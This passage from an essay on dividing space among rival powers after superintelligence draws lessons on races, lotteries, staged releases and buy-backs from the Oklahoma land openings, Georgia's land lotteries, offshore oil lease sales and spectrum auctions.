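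The experiment did not vary the competition, so it can't show whether a smaller remainder would calm a race. It does suggest that a race can escalate once one side takes a risk. Other contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review are more relevant to a guarantee for the loser, since people often took greater risks when a contest was closer to winner-take-all.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

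The best argument for settling shares of everything early is that a country may prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything, but only until somebody has won. Forethought makes this argument, and therefore includes agreements to share power among the tasks that people can do only before an intelligence explosion.

The argument doesn't depend on the two sides being equal. MacAskill writes that a country with an 80% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie. If the value of resources grows with their square root and the whole pie is worth 1, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.89 to the leader, compared with 0.8 for the gamble. The rival, with a 20% chance of winning, gains even more from a guaranteed 20%.

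But the range of splits both sides would accept narrows as the leader pulls ahead. If each party values a share at its square root, a party with a chance p of winning everything accepts any guaranteed share above p². So if North's chance is p, South needs at least (1 − p)² and can get at most 1 − p².

| North's chance of winning everything | Shares for South that both would accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% |
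| 80% | 4% to 36% |
| 95% | 0.25% to 9.75% |
| 99% | 0.01% to 2% |
| 100% | none |

Parties with linear wants don't mind the gamble, but they can still gain by avoiding the cost of the contest. In Tullock's model, each of two equal rivals expects to win half the prize and spends a quarter of its value, so racing leaves each with a quarter on average. Before racing, both would accept any division that gave each of them more than that, but afterward the money is spent and the winner owns everything.

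The trailing side has the most reason to hurry. Alexander reports that the *AI 2040* team thinks China might accept a joint regime partly because it is losing the race to America, so an enforced tie would be better for it. MacAskill suggests that China might even let the United States develop superintelligence alone, in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits and to protect Chinese sovereignty. Both sides would have to verify compliance, for example by tracking computing power and AI researchers. Forethought calls this "a hard ask", and it would be even harder to hold the United States to its promise once it no longer needed anything from China.

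An early deal of this kind has to cover shares of everything reachable. If it covered only the solar system, the winner could keep its promise in full and still take every other star. This is a serious argument against dividing a small first tranche and leaving the rest entirely open.

Another objection is that an early deal rewards whoever holds power now. It could give a dictatorship a permanent share of the universe and let one ruler decide how an enormous number of future people live. One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* objected similarly to giving large parts of space to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that the obvious alternative is an all-out contest over the future, and that people once fought wars over religion until they found that living and letting live worked better than most other deals. That reply is persuasive for rival faiths whose members are free to leave, but weaker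 for a ruler who can stop people leaving, so the division would need a right of exit as well as a ban on slavery and torture.

### Grabbing before the division

Announcing a final division could also start the race it was supposed to prevent. The critic who proposed the 1,000-light-year shells makes this argument against the *AI 2040* epilogue. If people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives, each will try to acquire as much as possible before then. They will take reckless bets, cut corners and oppose anything that might delay their gains, including safety measures. The critic thinks this is already happening, and points to popular jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass".

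The AI Futures Project has the same fear about a division based on bargaining power, so it proposes giving everyone a claim. The critic replies that people could still sell their claims to those who had accumulated wealth beforehand, so the incentive to accumulate it would remain. This objection seems correct, though its strength depends on how many people would sell.

Both sides' underlying objection is to a division that depends on what people hold when it is made. A final division into equal shares that nobody could sell would leave people nothing to gain by grabbing. For the same reason, the parties should base shares on numbers that nobody can change any more. Using population at the date of division would give states a reason to increase their populations, and might lead people to copy digital minds. A census taken before the talks began would avoid both problems.

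Dividing space in stages could weaken the rush if each round were a fresh contest. Suppose that strength decides every round, the first tranche is a tenth of everything, and the winner carries forward a fraction c of the advantage it would need to win the rest. The stake in the first round is then (0.1 + 0.9c)V. Two equal rivals would spend 5% of V before the first division if nothing carries over, and 50% if everything does, the same as they would spend on a single final division. Staging only postpones the rest of the spending, since the rivals still compete for each later tranche. The delay may be worthwhile if racing is unusually dangerous in the years around the arrival of superintelligence.

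### Fixing shares now and regions later

The parties could get the advantages of both approaches by agreeing now what fraction of every later tranche each will receive, and deciding later which galaxies make up that fraction. They would not need a map to agree on the fractions, and the agreement would still work if astronomers had miscounted the galaxies.

Some reason to race would remain, because some galaxies are worth more than others. Suppose the stronger party could secure the better half of each tranche, worth 55% of the total, leaving the other 45%. The prize for being ahead would be 10% of V, and two equal rivals would spend 5% of V on it instead of 50%. Assigning regions by lottery would remove that incentive. So would letting one party divide a tranche into two lots and the other choose, if both expected to value the lots equally.

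In the treaty that *Carving up the future* describes, Spain and Portugal fixed the regions instead of the shares. They drew a line through territory nobody had mapped, which left the size of each share to luck. They later quarrelled over the Moluccas, spice islands on the far side of the world, because the treaty didn't specify where the line ran there. If each side had been entitled to half of whatever turned up, it would have had less to gain from an unexpected discovery, although the two would still have had to agree on what the islands were worth.

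Leaving the regions open also tempts the parties to send craft to the best galaxies and argue about ownership after occupying them. Fixed shares would therefore need a limit on launches. The arrangement also works only if the parties expect to receive their shares. If North believes that South will ignore the treaty as soon as it is strong enough, q is as high as it would be with no treaty.

Fixing shares of the whole remainder also defeats much of the purpose of a reserve, because whatever the parties promise each other is no longer available to anyone else. But the race between North and South depends on how much each gets relative to the other, not on their combined total. They could agree to receive equal amounts of each tranche without fixing how large those amounts will be. Neither could then gain on the other by being ahead, and newcomers could still receive most of the tranche. North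 and South would, however, share an interest in keeping the newcomers' part small.

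## Evidence from land opened in rounds

Nobody has released space in rounds, but governments have released land that way. Between 1889 and 1906, the United States opened seven tracts of what is now Oklahoma, using races, then a lottery, then sealed bids. Georgia had held a series of land lotteries two generations earlier. Both governments took the land from Native nations. Most economic studies of the openings count the settlers' gains and losses but not the Native nations' losses.

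The dates and acreages in the table come mainly from the National Cowboy Museum's *Rushes to Statehood*.

| Opened | Taken from | Acres | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 1889 | Creek and Seminole | 1.89 million | Race |
| 22 September 1891 | Iowa, Sac and Fox, Potawatomi, Shawnee | 1.12 million | Race |
| 19 April 1892 | Cheyenne and Arapaho | 4.3 million | Race |
| 16 September 1893 | Cherokee | 6.36 million | Race |
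| May 1895 | Kickapoo | 0.18 million | Race |
| August 1901 | Wichita, Caddo, Kiowa, Comanche, Apache | 2.08 million | Lottery |
| December 1906 | Kiowa, Comanche, Apache | about 0.5 million | Sealed bids |

### The races

White settlers had pressed for this land since 1879. Groups known as Boomers moved in to found colonies, and troops repeatedly removed them. Congress opened the first tract in 1889, as the Boomers had wanted, but it gave earlier squatters no rights to the land.

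In each race, settlers waited at the boundary until noon and then rushed to occupy a plot of 160 acres, called a quarter-section. In 1889, anyone who entered early was supposed to lose the right to claim land there forever, but many people took the risk. The Legal Genealogist's *When the Boomers met the Sooners* (2019) describes settlers who waited for the signal, reached the choice plots and found "Sooners" already living on them. The boundary was about 300 miles long, so soldiers could not watch all of it. Proving afterwards when somebody had crossed must have been difficult, so the penalty, though severe, was probably a weak deterrent.

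Before the 1893 race for the Cherokee Outlet, the government tried to stop early entry by making everyone register at booths along the border. *Building a Life* (Brown, 1993) reports that more than 100,000 people came. The booths had far too few clerks, and some queues stretched more than a mile in extreme heat. Dozens of people fainted and a few elderly ones reportedly died. The registration requirement had created a second contest, for position in the queue, and some people bribed soldiers for a place near the front or sold the places they had.

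Several people often claimed the same plot, and disputes turned violent or lasted months or years in court. In the new towns, where lots were small and valuable, thieves took them by force or trickery. One man in Perry pitched a tent over a sleeping claimant, woke him and asked what he was doing in it. The claimant apologised and left, and didn't realise for two days that he had lost his lot.

According to popular accounts, 50,000 to 100,000 people raced for about 12,000 plots in 1889. Those figures are probably too high, because reporters wrote mostly from the towns, where the crowds were, and federal land records show far fewer people claiming farms. In 1892, settlers left about four-fifths of the land on offer unclaimed. In the Cherokee Outlet, Brown writes, settlers had claimed nearly every plot in the five eastern counties by 1894, but only 6% of the available land in dry Woodward County.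 A race for space would probably also draw a crowd to the nearest and richest systems and hardly anyone elsewhere, at least at first.

### What racing cost

Economists have long criticised rules that give a resource to whoever occupies it first. *Original Assignment of Private Property*, a survey of the subject, lists Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, among the critics. They worry that people use up the value of free land trying to get it.

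Suppose a plot will be worth $500 once a railway arrives in 1900, and that until then living on it costs a settler $50 a year more than it earns. If the plot belongs to whoever settles it first, anyone who waits for the railway will lose it to somebody who comes in 1899, who would lose it to somebody who comes in 1898, and so on. Ignoring interest, the winner arrives around 1890 and by 1900 has lost as much money living there as the plot is worth.

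Oklahoma's fixed opening dates limited this kind of waste, since settlers couldn't lawfully arrive years early, but they competed on speed instead. Before the 1893 race, traders sold thoroughbreds to the waiting crowds as sure winners. In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) tested whether settlers systematically competed this way, using over 73,000 homestead claims from the five races and the lottery of 1901. They found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper. They infer that spending on speed used up part of the land's value, as the contest model in the previous section predicts.

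*The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) concludes that competition used up "some, if not all" of what participants gained from free land. This leaves the share uncertain, but even a partial loss counts against a first-come rule for star systems. A race for star systems may also be more wasteful, because a faster horse is still useful on the farm afterwards, while fuel burned to speed up a probe is gone.

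### The defence of homesteading

Allen and Leonard also argue, in a talk that the Ronald Coase Institute's *Book Series on New Institutional Economics* describes, that giving land to homesteaders was an efficient way for the American government to establish control over contested land. A family living on a plot defends it, and thousands of families are hard for a rival to remove. On this view, some of the apparent waste gave the government control that it would otherwise have needed soldiers to establish.

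The races did bring settlers quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that Guthrie and Oklahoma City were home to 10,000 or more settlers by sunset on the first day in 1889. The countryside filled more slowly. In 1893 most successful claimants stayed only a few days before going home for supplies or their families, and left their land empty for weeks or months.

However, this is an argument for requiring settlers to live on the land, and it doesn't favour racing over other ways of choosing them. The 1901 lottery also gave land to homesteaders, and a year later its three new counties had more than 70,000 people.

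The people contesting the land were often the Native nations that lived there. Allen and Leonard find a surge in homesteading after about 1900, when the government had already surveyed most western land and the general view was that it had become too scarce to give away. They explain the surge as a strategy of occupying Native land with settlers. A way of dividing land that is efficient for the government can therefore dispossess other people. Quick occupation would be a disadvantage in a staged division of space, because the remainder has to stay empty until its release.

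### The lottery of 1901

The government abandoned land races because they led to disorder and violence. Ethan Allen Hitchcock, the Secretary of the Interior, complained of "utter disregard of law and order" at earlier openings. John Lacey, a congressman from Iowa, said that five or six men often claimed the same plot, that bloodshed often followed, and that it took an army to protect the settlers. He thought no other system Hitchcock chose could be worse than racing.

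According to HistoryNet's account of the lottery, people registered in person at El Reno or Fort Sill over 17 days in July. Clerks checked for duplicate entries and put 164,000 envelopes into two large revolving boxes, and young men who were too young to take part drew them out in public. People chose their land in the order their envelopes were drawn. About 13,000 won and 151,000 lost, and Hitchcock praised the losers for going home quietly.

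Everyone in the lottery had an equal chance, but the plots varied widely in value. The first person drawn for the southern district could choose land beside the new town of Lawton, which people expected to be worth $20,000 to $40,000. An average plot was worth at least $500, roughly a year's income. Galaxies also differ in value, so a lottery over regions of space would give very large shares to a few lucky people unless the regions were of similar worth.

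The lottery did not eliminate waste either. At $500 a plot, the 13,000 prizes gave each of the 164,000 registrants an expected gain of about $40. If travelling to register cost an average of $40 in fares, food and lost wages, the registrants together spent as much as the land was worth. Many came a long way, including an elderly couple and their two daughters who walked for a month after their draught animals died. A lottery among people on an existing list, such as a census, would avoid this cost because nobody would have to register.

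The expectation that little good land would be opened later probably made the crowd larger. Congressman John Stephens of Texas predicted that 50,000 people would want land because this was the last good reservation the country would open, and more than three times that number registered. Some had been camping at the boundary since the spring of 1900, and Hitchcock had to threaten to send troops against trespassers. He also warned that trespassers would gain no advantage over people who entered legally. The lottery made this warning much easier to believe, because someone who had already occupied a plot would still have to wait for their name to come up, and somebody ahead of them might choose it.

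It didn't solve every enforcement problem. One winner went to fetch his family from Kansas, came back to find a stranger on his claim, and had to go to court to get the stranger removed.

### Sealed bids for the Big Pasture

In the 1901 opening, the government held back 480,000 acres of grazing land for the tribes. Five years later it sold most of that land too, in an area known as the Big Pasture.

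The government probably changed the rule again to raise money, since the lottery had been orderly. It accepted sealed bids between 3 and 15 December 1906, and sold about 381,000 acres for just over $4 million. That came to $10.54 an acre, or nearly $1,700 for a quarter-section. (It had paid about $1.40 an acre for the Cherokee Outlet, but that was different land in an earlier year.) Buyers could pay in instalments but had to live on the land for five years.

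Officials rejected some bids as too low. They also left about 8,200 acres unsold because the only bidders had already won other land. Barring winners from buying more land reduced revenue somewhat, but it stopped rich bidders from collecting plots.

Bidding avoided the race and the month-long journeys to register, but it shut out people who couldn't raise the money. The government had already accepted that drawback in 1901, when it auctioned lots in the new towns. A congressional report from that year explained that the best lots had usually gone to a settler who arrived as "a walking arsenal".

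### Georgia's lotteries

In the Yazoo scandal of 1795, Georgia legislators took bribes to sell enormous tracts cheaply to speculators. The state later adopted lotteries, which were harder to corrupt with bribes, and gave away most of its land through eight of them between 1805 and 1833.

Under the usual rules, each adult white man who had lived in the state long enough got one chance, or two if he had a wife or children. Widows and orphans also received chances. Black and Native people got none. Winners paid only small fees and could sell their land at once without visiting it. People who had won in earlier rounds generally could not enter again, so each new round favoured those who had received nothing. This was the simplest form of the handicap for early winners suggested above for space, and the state could apply it easily because it ran every draw.

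The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie compared the winners and losers of the 1832 Cherokee land lottery. Almost every eligible man entered and about one in five won at random, so the two groups were otherwise alike. Eighteen years later the winners were richer, on average, by about the median man's total wealth. But the gain had mostly moved men from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top, and about the same share of each group was poor. The winners' sons were no wealthier or more literate than the losers' sons. An equal chance of a saleable plot did little for the poor in the long run, which weakens the case for using one-off grants of space to prevent lasting poverty.

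In other work, Bleakley and Ferrie studied plot sizes in Georgia, which surveyors had varied more or less arbitrarily between rounds. Although owners could freely buy, sell and combine land, the original plot size predicted farm size almost one-for-one for 50 to 80 years, and its influence took 150 years to disappear. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that poorly sized plots reduced the value of land in the area by 20% in the late nineteenth century. Trade in Georgia therefore seems to have moved land to whoever could use it best, as Goldstein and Salib claim it does, but only slowly. Trade between stars would take longer, so plot sizes in the first tranche deserve some care.

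### How the next round created pressure

A Georgian who lost one draw could hope to enter another only if the state acquired more land. In 1802 the federal government had promised to end Native land rights within Georgia as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The promise set no date and no agreed test for when those conditions were met, and Georgia's politicians constantly complained that the federal government was too slow to fulfill it.

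In 1825 a minority of Creek leaders signed away their nation's remaining land in Georgia. The Creek council had the main signatory killed, and the federal government replaced the treaty the next year, but the Creeks still lost nearly all of the land. Georgia held a lottery for it in 1827. After prospectors found gold on Cherokee land, the state surveyed that land too and held lotteries for it from 1832, three years before a minority of Cherokees signed a treaty giving it up. In 1838 troops forced most of the remaining Cherokees west, and thousands died.

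The lotteries probably added to this pressure, since nearly every white voter stood to gain a ticket from each new cession. It is hard to say how much they added, because neighbouring states without lotteries also demanded Native land, as the Boomers later did in Oklahoma with no lottery in prospect. Still, a schedule of future rounds gives everyone who expects a share a reason to want the next tranche opened on time, even if people are living there by then.

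### When the stronger party breaks the rules

Oklahoma's settlers mostly accepted the results because each settler was weak alone. Someone who lost in 1901 missed a chance worth about $40 and could not have fought the army for more. Settlers who acted together were harder to control. *Change in Private Property Institutions*, a study of the American frontier, describes how settlers formed "claim clubs" to undermine competitive land auctions. This cost the government revenue it had meant to spend on schools and infrastructure.

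The Native nations faced governments that could ignore their own rules. An 1867 treaty promised the Kiowas and Comanches that they would lose no more of their reservation unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued to stop the 1901 opening, arguing that officials had never properly obtained those signatures. In 1903, with settlers already on the land, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty. In 1832, the Court had ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the state still began the lottery a few months later.

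So an orderly lottery or auction is weak evidence of whether North would honour a division that South was too weak to enforce. Georgia's quarrel with the federal government over Creek land is a closer comparison, because both sides had troops. The governor sent in surveyors before the date set in the 1826 treaty and threatened to resist federal soldiers by force. President John Quincy Adams chose not to fight, and the surveyors finished their work.

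## Evidence from offshore lease sales and spectrum auctions

The openings in Oklahoma, which gave land to settlers, were over within two decades. The United States has sold companies leases on offshore oil tracts in rounds since 1954 and has auctioned radio spectrum to them since 1994. These programmes have lasted long enough for economists to study how bidders behave when they expect another round. They also show how well a government keeps to its own release schedule.

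### How the government leases the seabed

The federal government controls the seabed beyond the first few miles from the coast and divides it into blocks of up to nine square miles. The Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program* (2024) explains that the law requires the Department of the Interior to maintain a five-year programme of lease sales. The department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) asks for comments, publishes a draft and then a revised version, and sends the final version to the President and Congress. BOEM's *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program FAQs* lists comment and waiting periods that add up to 255 days, but the whole process can take years. BOEM first asked for comments on the 2024–2029 programme in July 2017, and the Secretary of the Interior approved it in December 2023.

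According to BOEM's *2024–2029 OCS Oil and Gas Leasing Program*, the Secretary can still decide "whether, when, and under what terms" to hold each sale after the program is approved, so the scheduled dates are not binding.

If a sale goes ahead, companies submit a sealed cash bid for each block they want. Officials open the bids in public, high bidders immediately pay a fifth of what they bid, and BOEM takes about three months to decide which bids to accept. The winner then pays rent and, once it produces anything, a royalty. If a company finds nothing or doesn't try, its lease ends after five to ten years, depending mainly on the depth of the water, and the government can offer the block again.

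### How the government sells spectrum

A radio licence lets its holder transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can award these licences only in ways Congress permits. Congress let it use lotteries from 1981. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026) reports that some winners never meant to offer a service and were eager to sell their licences for a large profit. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, partly to stop this.

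The FCC releases spectrum one band at a time. It chooses the frequencies, works out how to move or protect their current users, and writes the rules. Another agency negotiates with the military and other federal users. The FCC then usually sells all the licences in a simultaneous ascending auction. In each round, companies can raise the price of any licence, and bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids. A company that finds the Chicago licence too expensive can switch to the Detroit one, or give up both if one is useless without the other. Companies that stop bidding lose the right to bid later, so they can't hide their interest until the end.

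In June 2026, the FCC used this method to sell 200 licences in the AWS-3 band. Seventeen companies qualified, and the bidding lasted 72 rounds over three weeks. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) puts the proceeds at $3.57 billion. A winner that fails to pay owes the difference if the licence later sells for less, plus 20% of the lower of the two prices.

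Spectrum licence holders must also build networks. The original AWS-3 rules required a holder to cover 40% of the people in its area within six years and 75% within 12. Like lease expiry, this requirement discourages companies from buying licences only to keep them from others.

### Whether the schedules held

The 2024–2029 offshore programme planned three oil and gas lease sales in the Gulf of Mexico, in 2025, 2027 and 2029. The Department of the Interior called this the fewest in history and said it was the minimum needed to continue offshore wind leasing. A 2022 law forbids the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management to issue an offshore wind lease unless it has offered at least 60 million acres for oil and gas in the previous year.

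The programme took effect on 1 July 2024. On 4 July 2025, a new law ordered 30 sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet. The Gulf sales began in December 2025 and will continue every March and August until 2039, with a last one in March 2040, according to JPT, an oil industry journal. In *Interior Launches Expansive 11th National Offshore Leasing Program* (2025), the Department of the Interior then announced that the government would replace the rest of the 2024–2029 programme by October 2026. The draft replacement proposes 34 sales on top of those the law requires. In early November 2026, BOEM's *National OCS Oil and Gas Leasing Program* showed only two of the replacement's five steps complete, so the government had missed its October deadline.

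Spectrum auctions stopped for a time after Congress let the FCC's authority to hold them lapse on 9 March 2023, for the first time in 30 years. Congress had always set an expiry date for this authority and had always renewed it. In late 2022, it passed several short extensions, two of them for only a week. Members of both parties wanted auctions to continue, but they couldn't agree on the rest of the bills, which dealt with matters such as military frequencies and how to spend the auction revenue.

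The lapse lasted almost 28 months. The FCC believed it couldn't issue even the licences that companies had already won until Congress passed a law allowing it to. Meanwhile, companies kept buying spectrum from one another. A stalled release can therefore help early recipients, because newcomers have nobody else to buy from.

The 2025 law that ordered the offshore sales also restored the FCC's auction authority until September 2034. It requires the release of 800 megahertz of spectrum, with deadlines up to 2033, and excludes two bands from auction. The Congressional Budget Office expects the auctions to raise over $85 billion, and the Congressional Research Service says that Congress designed the timetable to meet budget targets. A government that depends on the proceeds may release a tranche because it needs the money, even if no one is ready to use it.

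The next new band goes on sale on 27 April 2027, according to *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (Neenan, 2026). The FCC hopes to hold three more auctions by the end of 2028, but *FCC Adviser Says More Spectrum Auction NPRMs Coming Soon* (Keith, 2026) reports that one commissioner doubts the agency can.

None of these changes took a lease or licence away from a company that already held one. The politicians changed only the terms for what they had not yet released. If space worked the same way, South should trust the five systems it receives now much more than a promise of 45 later. A treaty would probably be harder for North and South to change than a statute is for Congress, since each would need the other's consent. But if both wanted to speed up the releases, nobody else could stop them, and later generations might receive less than the schedule promised.

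### What happens when more is coming

Until 1983, the Interior Department asked companies which blocks interested them and offered a selection, often one or two hundred at a time. It then switched to area-wide sales, which offered every unleased block in a region at once. The first, in May 1983, offered about 7,000 blocks in the central Gulf.

Competition fell from roughly three bids per sold block under the old system to well under two afterwards. In 2018 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated that the average inflation-adjusted price per acre had dropped from about $9,000 to about $400.

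Area-wide sales can't account for all of that. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, companies had already leased many of the best shallow blocks, and the new sales included deep water that was expensive to drill. Congress's auditors tried to allow for such differences in 1985, and still estimated that the switch to area-wide leasing had cost the government about $7 billion in its early sales. Defenders of area-wide leasing point out that it let companies explore wherever they saw promise, and that royalties on the extra oil could make up for some of the lost bid money.

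The sales that Congress ordered in 2025 are also area-wide, with about 15,000 blocks on offer each time.

| Gulf sale | Time since the previous sale | Blocks that drew bids | Bids per such block | Total of high bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | two years | 181 | 1.2 | $279 million or $300 million |
| March 2026 | three months | 25 | 1.5 | $47 million |
| August 2026 | five months | 59 | 1.2 | $83 million |

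The December figures come from BOEM's *Big Beautiful Gulf 1 (BBG1) Oil & Gas Lease Sale*, which gives the higher total, and from industry reports, which give the lower one. BOEM's *Big Beautiful Gulf 2 (BBG2) Oil & Gas Lease Sale* covers the March sale, and the Department of the Interior's *Interior Advances American Energy Dominance with Third Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026) covers the August sale.

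Companies bought far less once the sales became frequent, although a war with Iran had pushed oil prices to a four-year high by the second sale. In August they bid on only 0.4% of the acreage, according to MarineLink's *Gulf of Mexico Lease Sale Attracts $82.7 Million in High Bids*. We would expect this if companies had saved up two years of demand for the first sale and knew they could easily wait for another, but three sales are too few to show that this was the reason. The average price of a block also didn't fall steadily. It was about $1.5 to $1.7 million in December, $1.9 million in March and $1.4 million in August.

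The government offered 216 blocks in Cook Inlet in March 2026 and received no bids, according to BOEM's *Big Beautiful Cook Inlet (BBC1) Oil and Gas Lease Sale*. The law still requires five more sales there. Offshore Engineer's *Alaska's Cook Inlet Set for Fresh Offshore Lease Sale* (2026) reports that the government has proposed holding the next one in early 2027.

To analyze sellers in this position, Ronald Coase imagined in 1972 that one person owned all the land in the United States. The owner could charge a high price by selling only some of it, but would then want to sell more, at a lower price, to people who had found the first price too high. Buyers who foresee this will wait. Coase argued that unless the owner can commit to holding land back, the price falls at once to what it would be if all the land were for sale. Later economists proved this claim, known as the Coase conjecture,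 for certain cases in which the seller can lower the price again very quickly.

Suppose a seller has 100 identical plots. Fifty buyers would pay up to 100 for one plot each, and another fifty would pay up to 40. If the seller can commit to selling only 50 plots, each fetches 100, for a total of 5,000. Otherwise, the keen buyers expect the seller to offer the other plots for 40 in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × (100 − 40) = 54 to them today, so they will pay no more than

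100 − 54 = 46 now.

The seller then receives 2,300 now and 2,000 a round later, together worth 4,100 today. If the rounds are closer together, so that the discount factor is 0.99, the first price drops to 40.6, hardly more than the price if the seller had offered everything at once.

Long gaps between rounds keep the price up. If the parties to a space treaty auctioned a tranche every century and buyers discounted at 1% a year, the discount factor would be 0.37 and keen buyers would pay about 78, but only if they trusted the parties to keep to the schedule. They would pay less if they thought the parties might add sales, as the United States did when it went from three to 30.

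Whether low prices are a problem depends on what the parties want. If they are selling galaxies to raise money, perhaps for people who missed the first tranche, they would want to make a credible promise to hold back the rest. If they mainly want to prevent a race, low prices are good news, because a state that expects to get more systems soon on equal terms will spend less on winning the ones available today. In Oklahoma in 1901, by contrast, the belief that little good land remained probably drew a larger crowd.

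A very large first tranche would also make a poor auction. If the parties sold the whole reachable universe at once, they would be offering more than two galaxies for every person alive. Most galaxies would attract one bid or none, and a few rich buyers could collect millions of them at the minimum price. Smaller rounds would bring more bidders to each galaxy, but would give some of them time to prepare for the next round.

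### What bidders learn between rounds

Oil fields often extend under more than one block, so a company that drills on its own block learns something about neighbouring blocks. In a 1988 paper, the economists Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter measured what that knowledge was worth by comparing companies that held a neighbouring block with those that didn't. They examined 114 blocks that the government sold between 1959 and 1969, all beside blocks where companies had already found oil or gas.

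Neighbours won 59 of the blocks and made an average profit of nearly $7 million on each. Other companies won 55 and roughly broke even. These outsiders did worst on the 19 blocks that no neighbour had bid for, where they lost an average of about $2.7 million, presumably because the neighbours knew those blocks were poor. Outsiders who understood this risk bid cautiously, which let neighbours win good blocks for less than they were worth. Often several companies held neighbouring blocks but only one bid, and Hendricks and Porter concluded that the neighbours were coordinating.

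In space, the owner of a system at the edge of the first tranche could learn more than anyone else about the unreleased systems nearby. This advantage would be smaller for things astronomers can measure from Earth, such as a star's brightness, than for the minerals on its planets. A treaty could require owners to publish their surveys before each auction, much as applicants for seabed mining must hand over data on the areas they give up.

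Bidders also learn about each other from round to round. In 2000, several European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. The economist Paul Klemperer, who had helped design the British auction, compared how much each government raised per person.

| Country | Auction in 2000 | Euros per head |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | March to April | 650 |
| Netherlands | July | 170 |
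| Germany | July to August | 615 |
| Italy | October | 240 |
| Austria | November | 100 |
| Switzerland | November to December | 20 |

Investors were losing confidence in telephone companies during the year, which explains part of the fall but not why the Dutch raised so little just before the Germans raised so much. Klemperer attributes much of the difference to the design of the auctions and to what companies had learned by then. At the British auction, nobody knew who would bid hardest. By the autumn, weaker companies had seen which rivals were likely to beat them, and some joined forces with those rivals instead of bidding against them. Nine companies planned to compete for four Swiss licences, but deals between them cut the number of bidders to four in the week before the auction. The Swiss government tried to change its rules but was legally bound by them, so it sold the licences at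 the minimum price.

Using the same auction for every tranche would be risky, because North and South would know each other far better by the third round than by the first. If nobody else could afford to bid, they could agree to split the tranche at a low price.

### Why incumbents keep winning

The Netherlands offered five 3G licences when it already had five mobile phone companies. Newcomers could see that they would probably lose, so hardly any took part. Thirteen companies bid in Britain, which had four mobile phone companies but offered five licences and reserved the largest for a newcomer.

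American spectrum auctions attract many companies, but the largest still win most of what is on sale. In the AWS-3 auction of 2026, Verizon spent $3.16 billion of the $3.57 billion total, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T together won 194 of the 200 licences and paid 99.7% of the total, while SpaceX won two of the other six licences.

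That doesn't prove the auction was unfair. A company that already owns towers and has millions of customers can make better use of another frequency than a newcomer can, so it can pay more. An auction is supposed to find the buyer who can do the most with a licence, but across many rounds, the same companies keep having the best use for the next licence.

If the parties auction later tranches, the British method is therefore worth copying, with part of each tranche set aside for bidders who hold little or nothing from earlier ones. In Britain, this didn't obviously reduce revenue, because the chance of winning attracted newcomers who pushed up the price of the other licences too. A party could get round this rule, as it could a cap on holdings, by setting up a new bidder to act for it.

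### What it costs to take something back

In the twentieth century, the FCC gave television stations their frequencies free of charge. Mobile phones later made some of those frequencies much more valuable for other uses, and in 2012 Congress authorised an auction to buy them back. The FCC held this "incentive auction" in 2016 and 2017.

In the first half of its incentive auction, the FCC offered each TV station a price for giving up its channel and lowered the offers round by round, keeping in the auction only the stations still willing to sell. In the second half, phone companies bid for the frequencies this would free. If their bids didn't cover what the stations wanted, the FCC tried again with a smaller amount of spectrum.

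| Attempt | Spectrum to clear | What stations wanted | What phone companies bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 megahertz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 megahertz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 megahertz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 megahertz | $10.05 billion | $19.8 billion |

The fourth attempt succeeded, and 175 stations shared the $10.05 billion. Nearly a thousand others had to change channels, which cost over $2 billion more and took until 2020. Investment firms had bought dozens of stations before the auction, hoping to sell their frequencies to the government.

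Clearing 50% more spectrum would have cost more than eight times as much, because the FCC would have needed stations that were much less willing to sell. A space treaty could run into the same problem. If the parties divided too much at the start, they might be able to buy back a few galaxies from owners who didn't care about them, but buying back most galaxies could be too expensive.

The United States is about to pay again to clear spectrum for an auction. The satellite companies that use the band for sale in 2027 say that moving will cost them $4.33 billion. Neenan reports that they could also receive up to $6.3 billion for moving quickly, and that airlines could receive $5.7 billion to replace equipment that the new signals might disturb. These payments would total $16.3 billion, between 27% and 54% of the $30 to $60 billion that the FCC expects to raise. Under the rules that the FCC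 (2026) adopted in July, the winning bidders pay these costs, so they will presumably bid less. The winners can't start using the frequencies until at least December 2030.

The American government could reclaim most spectrum licences for nothing when they expire, but it nearly always renews them for holders who have met their obligations, and companies invest on that assumption. An expiry date in a space treaty could lose its force in the same way once owners had built homes and industries around a star. The parties could instead write a buy-back price into each title at the start, when nobody yet knows which systems will be most valuable.

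Recovering a licence can be slow even when the holder never paid for it. Bidders placed winning bids on the 200 AWS-3 licences in an auction that began in 2014, but then withdrew or defaulted, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC's AWS-3 spectrum auction*. The FCC took more than 11 years to sell the licences again.

### Where the comparison fails

A company that drilled in an unleased block would soon face inspectors, courts and, if necessary, the coast guard. Regulators can trace an unlicensed transmitter and seize it. These powers keep unsold blocks and frequencies available for later rounds with very little effort, whereas guarding the undivided part of space would be among the hardest parts of any space treaty.

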